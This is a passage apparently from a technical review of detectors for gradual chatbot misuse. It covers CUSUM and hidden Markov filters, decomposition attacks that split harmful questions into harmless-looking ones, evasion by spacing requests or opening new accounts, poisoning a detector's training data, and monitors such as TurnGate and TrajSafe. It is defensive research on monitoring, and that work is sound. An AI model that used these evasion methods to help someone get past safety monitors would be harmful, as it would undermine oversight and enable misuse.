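The theorem also fixes n in advance, whereas a running detector can raise an alarm on any turn. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) studied CUSUM against an adversary who knows γ, the required average number of observations before a false alarm. The detection delay normally grows with the logarithm of γ, but it grows in proportion to γ if the adversary keeps the evidence per observation near 1/γ. For a γ of 1,000 turns and a misuser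 with a flag rate of 0.06, their formula gives a delay of roughly 450 turns. An ordinary user would set off the same alarm after 1,000 turns on average, so the alarm is very weak evidence of misuse.

Ramtin and colleagues also calculated how much damage such an adversary can do before detection. If damage per turn is proportional to the excess flag rate, the maximum total damage grows with √γ. A company that makes false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets a covert user do up to about ten times as much damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) uses a similar measure of damage, the size of the change multiplied by the delay.

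### What a low flag rate costs the user

A user can stay below the detector's threshold by spacing out harmful requests, but this is slow. With flag rates of 0.40 for harmful requests and 0.05 for everything else, a user who wants to keep an average flag rate of 0.07 can make a harmful request on only about one turn in 17, so twelve harmful questions take about 210 turns. A user can also split the task into requests that each draw fewer flags, but some of these may fail, and the answers may be less useful than a direct one. A detector that catches few people could therefore still reduce misuse by making it so slow or unreliable that users give up.

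How much this helps depends partly on how the user sends messages, since two hundred extra messages are a burden to type but easy to send with a program. It also depends on whether splitting a task makes the answers worse.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers those, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender can link all of a user's queries to one account.

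To measure how much the strong model helps, the researchers needed questions that the weak model could not answer alone. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and only 50 biology questions passed the third. (An appendix gives the number of candidates as 7,500.) The researchers relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

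Splitting a question into smaller ones to hide its purpose lowered accuracy on WMDP questions that the strong model would answer. But asking directly rarely works for a misuser. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the dangerous questions when asked directly and at most 18.7% under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals. Splitting raised this to 45.3%, and to 50.6% with a better-trained splitter, although GPT-5 answered only about half of the smaller questions. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the better splitter did almost as well as the best jailbreak (65.6% versus 67.3%).

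Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found something similar with whole tasks. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful projects, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon. They counted an attack as successful if it achieved at least half of the required components. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. In these tests, the rate rose mainly because the models refused less often. However, two of the models showed no meaningful increase, and two projects are a small sample.

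Failed requests also help the attacker by revealing what the detector blocks. In simulations from *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who stuck to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. A standard learning algorithm that saw only whether each request was allowed or blocked reached 99.4%. The company learns much less from the same decisions, since it can't tell from a block whether the person was a misuser.

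This is a reason to keep some alarms silent, for example by sending the account to a reviewer instead of blocking the next reply, though the misuse may continue in the meantime. The company should also keep the filter's probabilities private. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, 2020) gives a method for reconstructing a filter's transition and observation probabilities from its successive outputs.

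### From single prompts to user histories

Brown and colleagues also measured how hard split-up requests are to detect. They compared smaller questions derived from the dangerous questions with ones derived from ordinary WMDP questions, so a detector could not succeed just by recognizing biology. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

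Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split-up requests. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. A classifier with an AUC of 0.76 still provides some evidence from each prompt, which a detector could add up over a user's history.

The simplest per-user defence in Brown and colleagues' tests examines a window of the user's most recent prompts together. It worked well when half of a misuser's prompts were harmful, but failed when enough harmless prompts pushed the harmful ones out of the window. A better defence keeps up to 30 of the user's prompts with the highest harm scores, however old they are, and gives them to a language model to judge. In histories of 10 to 400 prompts, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama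 Guard.

The hidden Markov filter has no such store of suspicious prompts, and every unflagged turn lowers its estimated probability of misuse. With the running example's rates, the evidence points towards misuse on average only if more than about 37% of a user's turns are harmful requests. CUSUM is a little less vulnerable because its total cannot fall below zero, but harmless turns still cancel earlier flags.

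When one in 100 of a misuser's prompts was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of misusers, even the better defence had a precision of 13%, so most of its alarms were false. The paper also lists false positive rates, but these are one minus the precision and don't show what share of benign users would set off an alarm.

Later work supports the general idea of using history. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that read everything so far did better on split-up tasks than those that read only the latest message. The improvement in AUC ranged from 0.033 to 0.089 across the nine models tested, and every model improved. Isak and Dressman propose keeping a list of the harmful components each user has obtained. Harmless sessions and repeated requests leave the list unchanged, so a user cannot dilute it. But someone has to write down the components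 of each kind of attack in advance, and the method assumes that the attacker uses one account and does not adapt.

### Conversations, accounts and linked accounts

A detector can add up evidence only within the record it keeps. Suppose someone makes 12 harmful requests with a flag rate of 0.40. In a single record, these supply 6.7 nats of evidence on average, or nearly 800 to 1. If the person splits them equally among four records, each record gets an average of 1.7 nats, or about 5 to 1, which is far too little for an alarm.

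If the company tracks conversations, a user can escape detection by starting a new one. Tracking accounts solves this but fails when people open several accounts, as the Iranian operator in Anthropic's report did. Linking accounts can reunite the evidence, but a wrong link mixes the flags of unrelated people. With a threshold of 6.91, CUSUM's false-alarm rate is at most 4% for a benign history of 40 turns. If the company merges 50 such histories, the same formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer constrains the false-alarm rate.

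*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to link related activity by its content. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups similar requests from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model read the most suspicious ones together. In a simulation with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The advantage was larger when attacks made up more of the traffic.

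Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full access to its scores and groups. They found that superficial changes could scatter one attack over several groups, so the researchers made the system compare each request with more than one group. Attackers also reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts, which unexpectedly made even ordinary jailbreaks easier to detect. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a sufficiently determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

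Sun and colleagues explain why better analysis of the requests cannot fully solve this problem. Three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful program. They could belong to one person, who combines the answers, or to three strangers. If the company sees identical requests and account information in both cases, no detector can tell the two cases apart.

To measure the effect of this, they built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole but will complete in parts, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same parts. They then tested an idealized detector that always correctly identified which part a request would provide. When it tracked accounts separately, attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded. Tracking all accounts together stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matching benign requests. None of the ten defences they tested reliably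 stopped attacks while blocking at most 1% of matching requests and 0.5% of other traffic.

This is a demanding test, because the benign requests ask for exactly what the attacker needs. If such requests make up only 1% of a company's traffic, blocking 22% of them means refusing about 0.2% of all benign requests, which might be acceptable if the danger is very serious. Sun and colleagues' data can't show how common such requests are in practice.

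Stable identities keep the evidence about a misuser together and make new accounts stand out. When benign users in the simulation kept recognizable accounts and attackers had only one attempt, blocking selected requests from new accounts stopped every attack and also blocked 0.8% of matching benign requests. That share rose to 17.5% if benign users also appeared under new accounts. When attackers could retry, they succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

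How much a detector can hinder misuse depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account. If an alarm closes an account after 12 harmful requests on average, a project that needs 60 takes about five accounts. If accounts are free, this is a small inconvenience. Payment or identity checks would make new accounts harder to get, but they also reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

### Tampering with the training data

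Users can also affect a detector through the data the company uses to fit it. William Caballero, Roi Naveiro and colleagues have studied how corrupted data can change what a hidden Markov model infers. The danger is greatest for the parameters the company estimates from the fewest observations.

If a million turns have an ordinary flag rate of 0.05, someone would have to add more than 10,000 flagged turns to raise the estimate to 0.06. But if only 100 of the million turns are risky, and 40 of those have flags, another 100 flagged turns assigned to the risky state would raise its estimated flag rate from 0.40 to 0.70. The detector would then be tuned to blatant misuse, so turns from a real misuser with a flag rate of 0.25, which on average had counted as evidence of misuse, would now count as evidence against it. A burst of crude misuse could have the same effect, even if nobody was trying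 to manipulate the detector.

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes a model that limits the influence of contaminated observations, even when they fill a whole batch. This is most useful for measurements that can take extreme values. A flag is always 0 or 1, so no single flag looks abnormal, and the damage comes from many plausible ones. For flags, limiting how much any one account can contribute to the fit is probably more useful. The company can also use only reviewer-checked cases to estimate the risky flag rate, and test each new fit on a fixed set of labelled conversations before using it.

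### Planning for the worst flag rate

Designing CUSUM for the lowest flag rate in a range also limits how much users can gain by adapting. Each flag raises the score and each unflagged turn lowers it, so any misuser with a higher flag rate will reach the threshold sooner on average.

The table gives the approximate number of turns of misuse needed to collect evidence of 1000 to 1. A dash means the score falls on average, so an alarm would come only by chance.

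| Real flag rate of the misuser | Designed for 0.40 | Designed for 0.15 | Designed for 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12 | 19 | 57 |
| 0.15 | – | 98 | 213 |
| 0.07 | – | – | 1,800 |

Designing for 0.15 seems a reasonable compromise, since it delays the detection of blatant misuse by only about six turns. Designing for 0.07 makes that delay much longer and gains very little, because hardly any conversations last 1,800 turns.

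The company can do better by running all three detectors at once. It has to raise each threshold by ln 3, or 1.1 nats, to keep the same limit on false alarms. Detecting misuse then takes about 14 turns at a flag rate of 0.40 and about 114 turns at a rate of 0.15. A hidden Markov model can do much the same with several risky states, each with its own flag rate.

Neither approach helps distinguish misusers from innocent users with similar flag rates. If many ordinary users have a flag rate of 0.15, the company may have to set the lowest rate in its range above 0.15 and accept that it will usually miss misusers who stay below that minimum.

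## Hidden Markov detectors in network security, fraud and online grooming

People who break into computers, use stolen cards or steal from their employers also try to look ordinary, and researchers have used hidden Markov models to detect them since the 1990s. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested the model on attacks against Unix programs. *Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Hidden Markov Model* (Srivastava, Kundu and colleagues, 2008) applied it to card payments. *A New Take on Detecting Insider Threats* (Rashid, Agrafiotis and Nurse, 2016) used it to look for employees who turn against their organization. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a neural network to follow intrusions that unfold in stages.

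| Study | Hidden states | Observations | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrender and colleagues | 20 to 60 unnamed states per program | System calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system | Known attacks from public advisories, plus some malicious programs from a real break-in |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Types of purchase | Price range (low, medium or high) | Simulated |
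| Rashid and colleagues | 10 to 50 unnamed states per employee | 7 or 16 kinds of action, such as logging on or copying a file | Simulated |
| Tijjani and colleagues | Five stages of an intrusion | 14 types of security alert | Simulated |

Only the last of these models has hidden states that represent wrongdoing. The other three learn what is normal for one program, cardholder or employee, and raise an alarm when behavior becomes improbable. They need no examples of attacks, which helps when confirmed cases are rare, but they can only detect that behavior is unusual.

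### Alarms for improbable behavior

Warrender and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to each program's normal system calls. The detector raised an alarm at any call that required a very improbable transition or observation. They compared it with three simpler methods, including stide, which lists every sequence of six consecutive calls in the normal data. Stide raises an alarm when enough of the latest 20 sequences are missing from the list.

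The hidden Markov model and stide each caught 96.9% of intrusions on average, with thresholds chosen to catch more than 95%. Neither consistently had fewer false alarms. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. Training time is no obstacle for a misuse filter because it has two states instead of 40.

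The comparison is a poor test of how well a hidden Markov model adds up weak evidence, because the hidden Markov detector reacted to single calls. Stide did add up evidence, by counting unfamiliar sequences much as a company might count flags. Accuracy varied more between programs than between methods, and Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the method of analysis. This result is more useful for chat, and it is another reason to improve the misuse classifier before refining the model of its flags.

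The researchers also modeled a printing program, whose jobs differ mainly in length and therefore in how many pairs of "read" and "write" calls they contain. Models with random starting values used most of their states for these pairs and were less likely to recognize the attack. Accuracy improved when the researchers set aside one state for reading and one for writing before training. The same change might help a chat model that would otherwise waste its second state on fiction and security conversations.

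The card-fraud model has a similar design. Srivastava and colleagues trained it on a cardholder's normal spending, and it rejects a payment that makes the recent sequence of price ranges much less probable. They reported close to 80% accuracy on simulated transactions. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 80% accurate if fewer than one payment in five were fraudulent. The model also uses only price ranges, so a thief who kept to the cardholder's usual amounts would be hard to detect.

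Rashid and colleagues came closer to the problem of gradual misuse. They used synthetic logs of 1,000 employees over 18 months, 70 of whom carried out one of three kinds of attack. The researchers trained a separate model for each employee on the first five weeks. For every later week, the system computed the probability of that week's actions and then updated the model with them. At its best setting, the detector had an AUC of 0.830 and caught 85% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Since it scores each employee every week, an organization of 1,000 people would get about 200 false alarms a week. The true performance may be lower, because the researchers compared settings on the same data they used to report the results. They also didn't run a competing method on these logs, and compared the model with a support vector machine only on a toy example of 20 short sequences.

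The most important setting was how much of the old model to keep at each training step. Keeping 90% gave an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing, and keeping 5% gave the best result. The detector therefore worked best when it compared each week mainly with the recent past. This suits sudden attacks, such as an employee who begins working after hours and uploads files to WikiLeaks in a single week. But Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot recognize someone who downloads sensitive files over many months, because the model learns to treat that behavior as normal.

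A company that learned each chat user's normal flag rate would have the same weakness. A user could go from a flag rate of 5% to 40% in 35 weeks by adding one percentage point a week, and no week would look very different from the one before. Warrender and colleagues warned in 1999 that an intruder could train a continually updated detector to accept an attack. A fixed baseline would avoid this but raise false alarms on users whose legitimate work changes.

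Learning only normal behavior also helps little when the observations are yes-or-no flags. Forty system calls can form about four billion different sequences of six, so an attack can differ from normal behavior in many ways, whereas six flags can form only 64 sequences. If ordinary turns are flagged independently at a rate of 0.05, changing any 0 to a 1 makes the string 19 times less probable. The least probable eight-turn strings are therefore those with the most flags, so the detector is equivalent to counting flags.

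### Following an intrusion through its stages

Tijjani and colleagues' model is closer to a misuse filter because it infers how far an attack has progressed. The five stages are gaining entry, communicating with the attacker's server, gaining higher privileges, searching for data, and sending the data out. A neural network converts the alerts into numerical features, which the hidden Markov model uses to estimate the current stage and predict the next.

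The researchers generated 126,948 alerts from rules about how such attacks proceed. (They give the share of alerts that belong to attacks as 40% in one place, but their counts imply 63%.) They then compared their accuracy at predicting the next step with published figures for an earlier hidden Markov model that had no neural network:

| Alerts seen so far | Hidden Markov model alone | With the neural network |
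|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | About 70% |
| 3 | 72.8% | Nearly 88% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 98–100% |

The neural network seems to help most when there is little evidence, which is also when improvement matters most for a misuse detector. However, the researchers took the plain model's figures from an earlier publication rather than rerunning that model on their own alerts. The high accuracy after four alerts is unsurprising, because a complete attack has only five steps and each type of alert belongs to just one stage. An alert about the anonymity network Tor, for example, always means that data is leaving. The alerts in these data therefore nearly reveal the hidden state, whereas a chat flag can easily come from either state.

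These figures also measure how well the system predicts the course of an attack. A company would need to know how often the system mistakes harmless activity for an attack, which these figures don't measure.

Skilled intruders sometimes complete a step without setting off an alert. To allow for this, Tijjani and colleagues use the probability of moving from stage i to stage j in two steps,

P(xₜ₊₂ = j | xₜ = i) = Σᵣ a(i,r)·a(r,j),

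which sums over every stage r that the attack could have passed through in between. In matrix terms this is the square of the transition matrix, and longer gaps use higher powers. Suppose an attack moves on one stage with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It cannot go from entry to higher privileges in one step, but it does so in two with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the communication step went unseen, the sequence of alerts still makes sense.

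The modified decoder tries several gap lengths and keeps the most probable one, but only where the record marks an observation as missing. An undetected step usually leaves no such mark. Tijjani and colleagues did not test how well the method handles missing alerts by removing alerts from complete attacks.

The difficulty is greater in chat, where a missed request leaves a 0 that counts as evidence of innocence. The company can't ignore all zeros, either, because an ordinary user flagged at a rate of 0.05 per turn draws two flags on average in 40 turns. Without zeros to offset them, those two flags would multiply the odds of the risky state by 64. Bridging gaps is appropriate only for turns the classifier never scored, for example because of an outage.

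### Grooming conversations

In online grooming, an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them. It is probably the closest parallel to escalation with a chatbot, since the early messages can be harmless on their own and the purpose becomes clear only later. Rachel O'Connell's influential typology has five stages: forming a friendship, forming a relationship, assessing the risk of discovery, establishing exclusivity, and introducing sexual topics.

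Real conversations don't always follow this order. Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012), in *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, had a psychologist label 75 chats with these stages and a sixth in which the adult proposes to meet. They calculated the probabilities of moving between stages. Forming a relationship was the most common stage, and proposals to meet recurred during the chats, although the theory placed them at the end. *Online child sexual offenders language use in real time chats* (2021), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, notes that other researchers did not always find all five stages and that some found a cyclical pattern. A model that only allowed moves to later stages would therefore fit these conversations badly.

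Gupta and colleagues' transition matrix describes an ordinary Markov chain with no hidden states, because a person had labelled the stages. Two later detectors also build on judgments of individual messages or short stretches of chat, but neither uses a hidden Markov model.

*Analysis of Online Conversations to Detect Cyberpredators Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gave each message one of four labels: personal information, sexual language, arranging a meeting or keeping the relationship secret, and none of these. A recurrent neural network then classified each conversation from its sequence of labels, without using the text. It caught 29 of 31 predatory conversations (94% recall) and raised false alarms on 3 of 65 others (4.6%). This is encouraging for a detector that uses only a classifier's output, though the test included only conversations of more than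 130 messages.

If any label other than "none of these" counts as a flag, 47% of messages in predatory conversations were flagged, compared with 12% in the others. If flags were independent, a message from a predatory conversation would supply about 0.37 nats of evidence on average, and 19 messages would be enough for odds of 1000 to 1. After 130 messages, even a simple count of flags would almost never be wrong. Yet the network misjudged 5 of 96 conversations. Its training set of only 384 conversations may have been too small, but more likely some harmless conversations contain far more suspicious messages than others. Local independence seems to fail here much as it does for novelists and nurses who use a chatbot.

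Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, tried to detect predators while a conversation was still under way. Their system uses a language model to judge the latest 50 messages together, moves this window forward as new messages arrive, and raises an alarm when about half of the last ten windows look predatory. The best of three versions had a recall of 96%, and 82% of its alarms were correct. A larger language model raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer predators and usually caught them later.

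Successive windows share almost all their messages, so a hidden Markov filter that treated them as independent would count the same evidence many times. The simple count avoids the worst errors from this overlap because it doesn't convert the windows into a probability.

The results also don't show how often the system would falsely flag long, harmless conversations. The grooming chats averaged about 2,000 messages, but Vogt and colleagues had no complete harmless chats, so they measured accuracy on segments of at most 150 messages. Their figures imply false alarms on roughly 2.6% of the harmless segments. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 segments would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

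All three grooming studies relied on transcripts from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers posed as children in conversations with real offenders. A volunteer who wants evidence for a conviction may respond differently from a child. Some offenders worried about being caught and asked whether they were talking to the police, but they had no reason to disguise their messages from these detectors, which did not yet exist. The network intrusions and simulated attacks weren't designed to evade the detectors either, so none of these results shows how a hidden Markov model performs against someone who knows about it.

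### Forced order and specific alerts

Intruders usually need access to a computer before they can gain higher privileges on it, and they have to find data before stealing it. These technical constraints make the transition matrix informative. A groomer has more freedom but still needs to gain a child's trust. A chatbot user may need no preparation, and can ask for the most dangerous part of a task in the first message or collect the parts in any order. If a company copied the strict stages of an intrusion model, its detector could assign zero probability to the stage such a user had actually reached.

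The difference in length is smaller than it seems. Unix programs often make a thousand or more system calls, and grooming chats can have thousands of messages, but the complete attacks in Tijjani and colleagues' study produce only five correlated steps. Five observations are enough because each alert summarizes a lot of network traffic and points to a particular stage. A yes-or-no flag is much less specific. With unrestricted transitions, a five-stage model of flags would have 29 parameters, and the general guarantee that such a model is identifiable requires nine consecutive turns.

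A company that wants to follow stages in short conversations would therefore do better to have its classifier label each turn, for example as "background question", "request for a method" or "help with avoiding detection". Some labels would be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' test, the classifier found only 64% of the messages about meetings or secrecy. But a hidden Markov model can allow for wrong labels just as it does for wrong flags. The company's model should also let users start at any stage and move back as well as forward.

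## Detectors that read the conversation itself

A label such as "request for a method" preserves more of a message than a binary flag does, but a detector that reads the conversation can use the full text. For example, it could detect that a user is asking, in their eighth question, for the one part missing from the first seven answers, which a sequence of binary flags can't show.

### What flags leave out

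Let X be the user's purpose, T the text of the conversation and Y the flags. The classifier computes Y from T alone, so someone who has the text learns nothing more about X from the flags. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; T),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No way of processing the text can add information about the user's purpose.

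A detector that reads the text can also run the classifier on it, get the same flags and apply the same filter. The best text-reading detector is therefore never worse than the best flags-only detector, and it is better whenever the flags leave out useful information.

Even the step from scores to flags can lose a lot. Suppose 80% of ordinary turns have a low score, 15% a middling one and 5% a high one, and that the shares for risky turns are 30%, 30% and 40%. If only high scores count as flags, the flag rates are those of the running example, and a risky turn supplies 0.556 nats of evidence on average. With all three bands it supplies

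0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.15) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.745 nats.

Collecting evidence of 1000 to 1 then takes about 9 turns instead of 12. The text contains at least as much information as the scores, and probably much more.

However, the inequality applies to the best possible reader, and real readers can fall far short of that. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either a full conversation or only its last five turns. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). None of the models did better with the full conversation. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns, perhaps because harmless early messages interfered with its classification.

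The inequality also assumes that both detectors cover the same conversations. A detector that reads only today's conversation may have less information about a user than a filter with a year of flags.

### Summaries of turns instead of flags

*DeepContext*, the recurrent detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built at the security company Highflame, replaces each flag with an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents a message's meaning. A small language model computes the embedding for each user message, giving extra weight to words that matter for detecting attacks. A recurrent network then combines the embedding with its state from the previous turn. The final classifier receives both the new state and the latest embedding, so a blatant request can still stand out after a long harmless history.

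On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations, the detector had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, which implies false alarms on about 3.5% of the benign conversations. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine alternatives. But the attacks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations only four, so the network could have gained some accuracy by becoming more likely to flag a conversation as it went on. Its training data also included other examples from some of the collections that supplied the test attacks.

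*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from another security company, Zscaler, describes a more detailed design. One network reads each turn separately, up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a summary embedding. A second network compares the summaries with each other and can look back at individual words in any turn. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which takes about 38 million comparisons per layer for 24 turns of 256 tokens. Reading the turns separately reduces this to about 1.6 million, plus a smaller number for the second network.

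On 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks, the detector had a recall of 92.1%, a false-alarm rate of 2.8% and an F1 of 0.939. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the turn embeddings lowered recall to 75.6% and raised the false-alarm rate to 4.6%. The relationships between turns, which an average loses, therefore seem to matter.

Claude Opus 4.7, given the same task, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The comparison gives the specialized detector an advantage, because the 98,626 conversations it was trained on shared many attack strategies and some sources of benign chat with the test. The test also doesn't show how early the detector would raise an alarm, because the detector judged each conversation as a whole. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, so a patient user could continue the conversation until it no longer includes the incriminating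 messages.

The two F1 values are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test. Attacks made up 21% of the conversations in the *DeepContext* test and 42% in Zscaler's. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, *DeepContext* would have an F1 of about 0.88 on a test with 42% attacks, which would close almost half of the gap between the two.

### The reply that completes the harm

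Neither of these detectors judges the reply that the assistant is about to give. A user may ask all the right questions and receive only generalities, in which case the conversation has enabled little harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore look for the first turn on which the reply would complete something harmful:

t* = min{t : Suff(hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ; g) = 1}.

Here h is the conversation so far, q is the new message and r is the reply the assistant has written but not yet sent. Suff equals 1 if together they contain enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g. The ideal monitor blocks the reply on turn t*. If it blocks earlier, it may refuse people who are only exploring a subject, and if it blocks later, the user already has what they need.

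A hidden Markov filter estimates only whether the user is in the risky state, not how close they are to a working method. Two users can have identical flags even if one needs one more answer to get a working method and the other needs ten.

To train their TurnGate monitor, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker collect information through harmless-looking questions until an evaluator judged that it had enough. This produced 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. Another 8,000 dialogues were benign and started from harmless questions with similar technical vocabulary. The researchers first trained a model with four billion parameters on the correct decision for each turn. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for blocking on turn t* and penalties for blocking too early, blocking too late or stopping a benign dialogue.

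The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues from goals that it had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Benign dialogues blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked on turn t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, full dialogue and reply | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, full dialogue and reply | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
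| TurnGate, full dialogue and reply | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard 3 was given the whole dialogue and missed almost every attack. Context therefore helps little when a classifier has learned to recognize only explicit harm. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when given less text, but it also blocked twice as many benign dialogues, and the two versions had different instructions.

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks in time, but it acted too early in half of those cases. Its false-alarm rate was also much too high for everyday use, though the rate could well be lower on ordinary traffic because the benign dialogues were deliberately difficult.

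TurnGate's ability to detect attacks transferred only partly to new subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When attackers could adapt to TurnGate's decisions, 26% succeeded within five attempts and nearly 68% within 25.

### Advice to the assistant

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor trained to read each new message and, in some cases, send the assistant a private instruction before it answers. TrajSafe usually sends nothing, but it can tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

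The training reward gives equal weight to a harmless outcome and to restraint, which means one or two interventions in a malicious conversation and none in a benign one. To let the monitor learn from comparisons, the researchers tried several instructions at the same point in a conversation and observed how each turned out.

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe with simulated users who followed multi-step plans, 132 of them malicious and 146 benign. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful help in 86.4% of the malicious conversations without a monitor and in 9.9% with TrajSafe. The share of benign conversations with an unnecessary refusal rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. With the best of the ready-made safety classifiers, harmful help fell to 29.6%, but unnecessary refusals rose to 55.5%. TrajSafe lengthened the average turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds. The simulated users did not try to get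 around the monitor, so the results may not hold for people who do. The tests also covered only single sessions.

A company could use a hidden Markov filter to trigger the same kinds of action. The less an action harms ordinary users, the lower its threshold can be. If wrongly blocking a user is as bad as missing a risky turn, the threshold is 0.5. If asking an ordinary user about their purpose does only a ninth as much harm as blocking them, and asking works as well as blocking on a risky user, the threshold falls to 0.1. In the eight-turn example, the filter would then act on turn 3 instead of turn 5. The user's answer would also be new evidence, but the filter would need a classifier that can judge it, and people with harmful purposes can lie.

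### Near-perfect scores on synthetic conversations

Some detectors that read the full transcript have almost perfect results. Mishra and colleagues, whose fixed-weight score did little better than guessing, also tested such detectors on a benchmark of 1,200 conversations with eight user turns each. Half build up to something harmful, and the other half are benign counterparts on the same topics. GPT-4o-mini separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. On a later version with more kinds of misuse and more varied wording, the small classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard reached AUCs of 0.996 and 0.992.

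The three signals in their own system summarize the text much more crudely:

- Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the user's original aim and that of the conversation now.
- Disclosure adds up what the assistant has revealed about each person or organization, with weights from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones.
- Compliance is the slope of a line fitted to the assistant's recent refusals, with its sign reversed so that fewer refusals mean a higher score.

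CRA-Net, the small recurrent network that combines these signals with five other measurements, reached an AUC of 0.993 on the original benchmark. Its AUC fell to 0.829 after a language model paraphrased the templates used to build the conversations. Much of the original score had come from recognizing stock sentences. A variant trained to ignore differences between kinds of misuse scored 0.919 on both versions.

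Mishra and colleagues then tested the detectors on 750 attacks that they describe as human-written and 222 benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. Every conversation had three user turns.

| Detector | AUC on synthetic conversations | AUC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 | 0.997 |

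Almost nothing in the synthetic test results suggested that Llama Guard would do so much worse than Qwen3Guard. CRA-Net's score of 0.919 means that it ranked the conversations well, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of the benign chats. The attacks and the benign chats also came from different collections, so a detector could have told them apart by differences in style or subject unrelated to harm.

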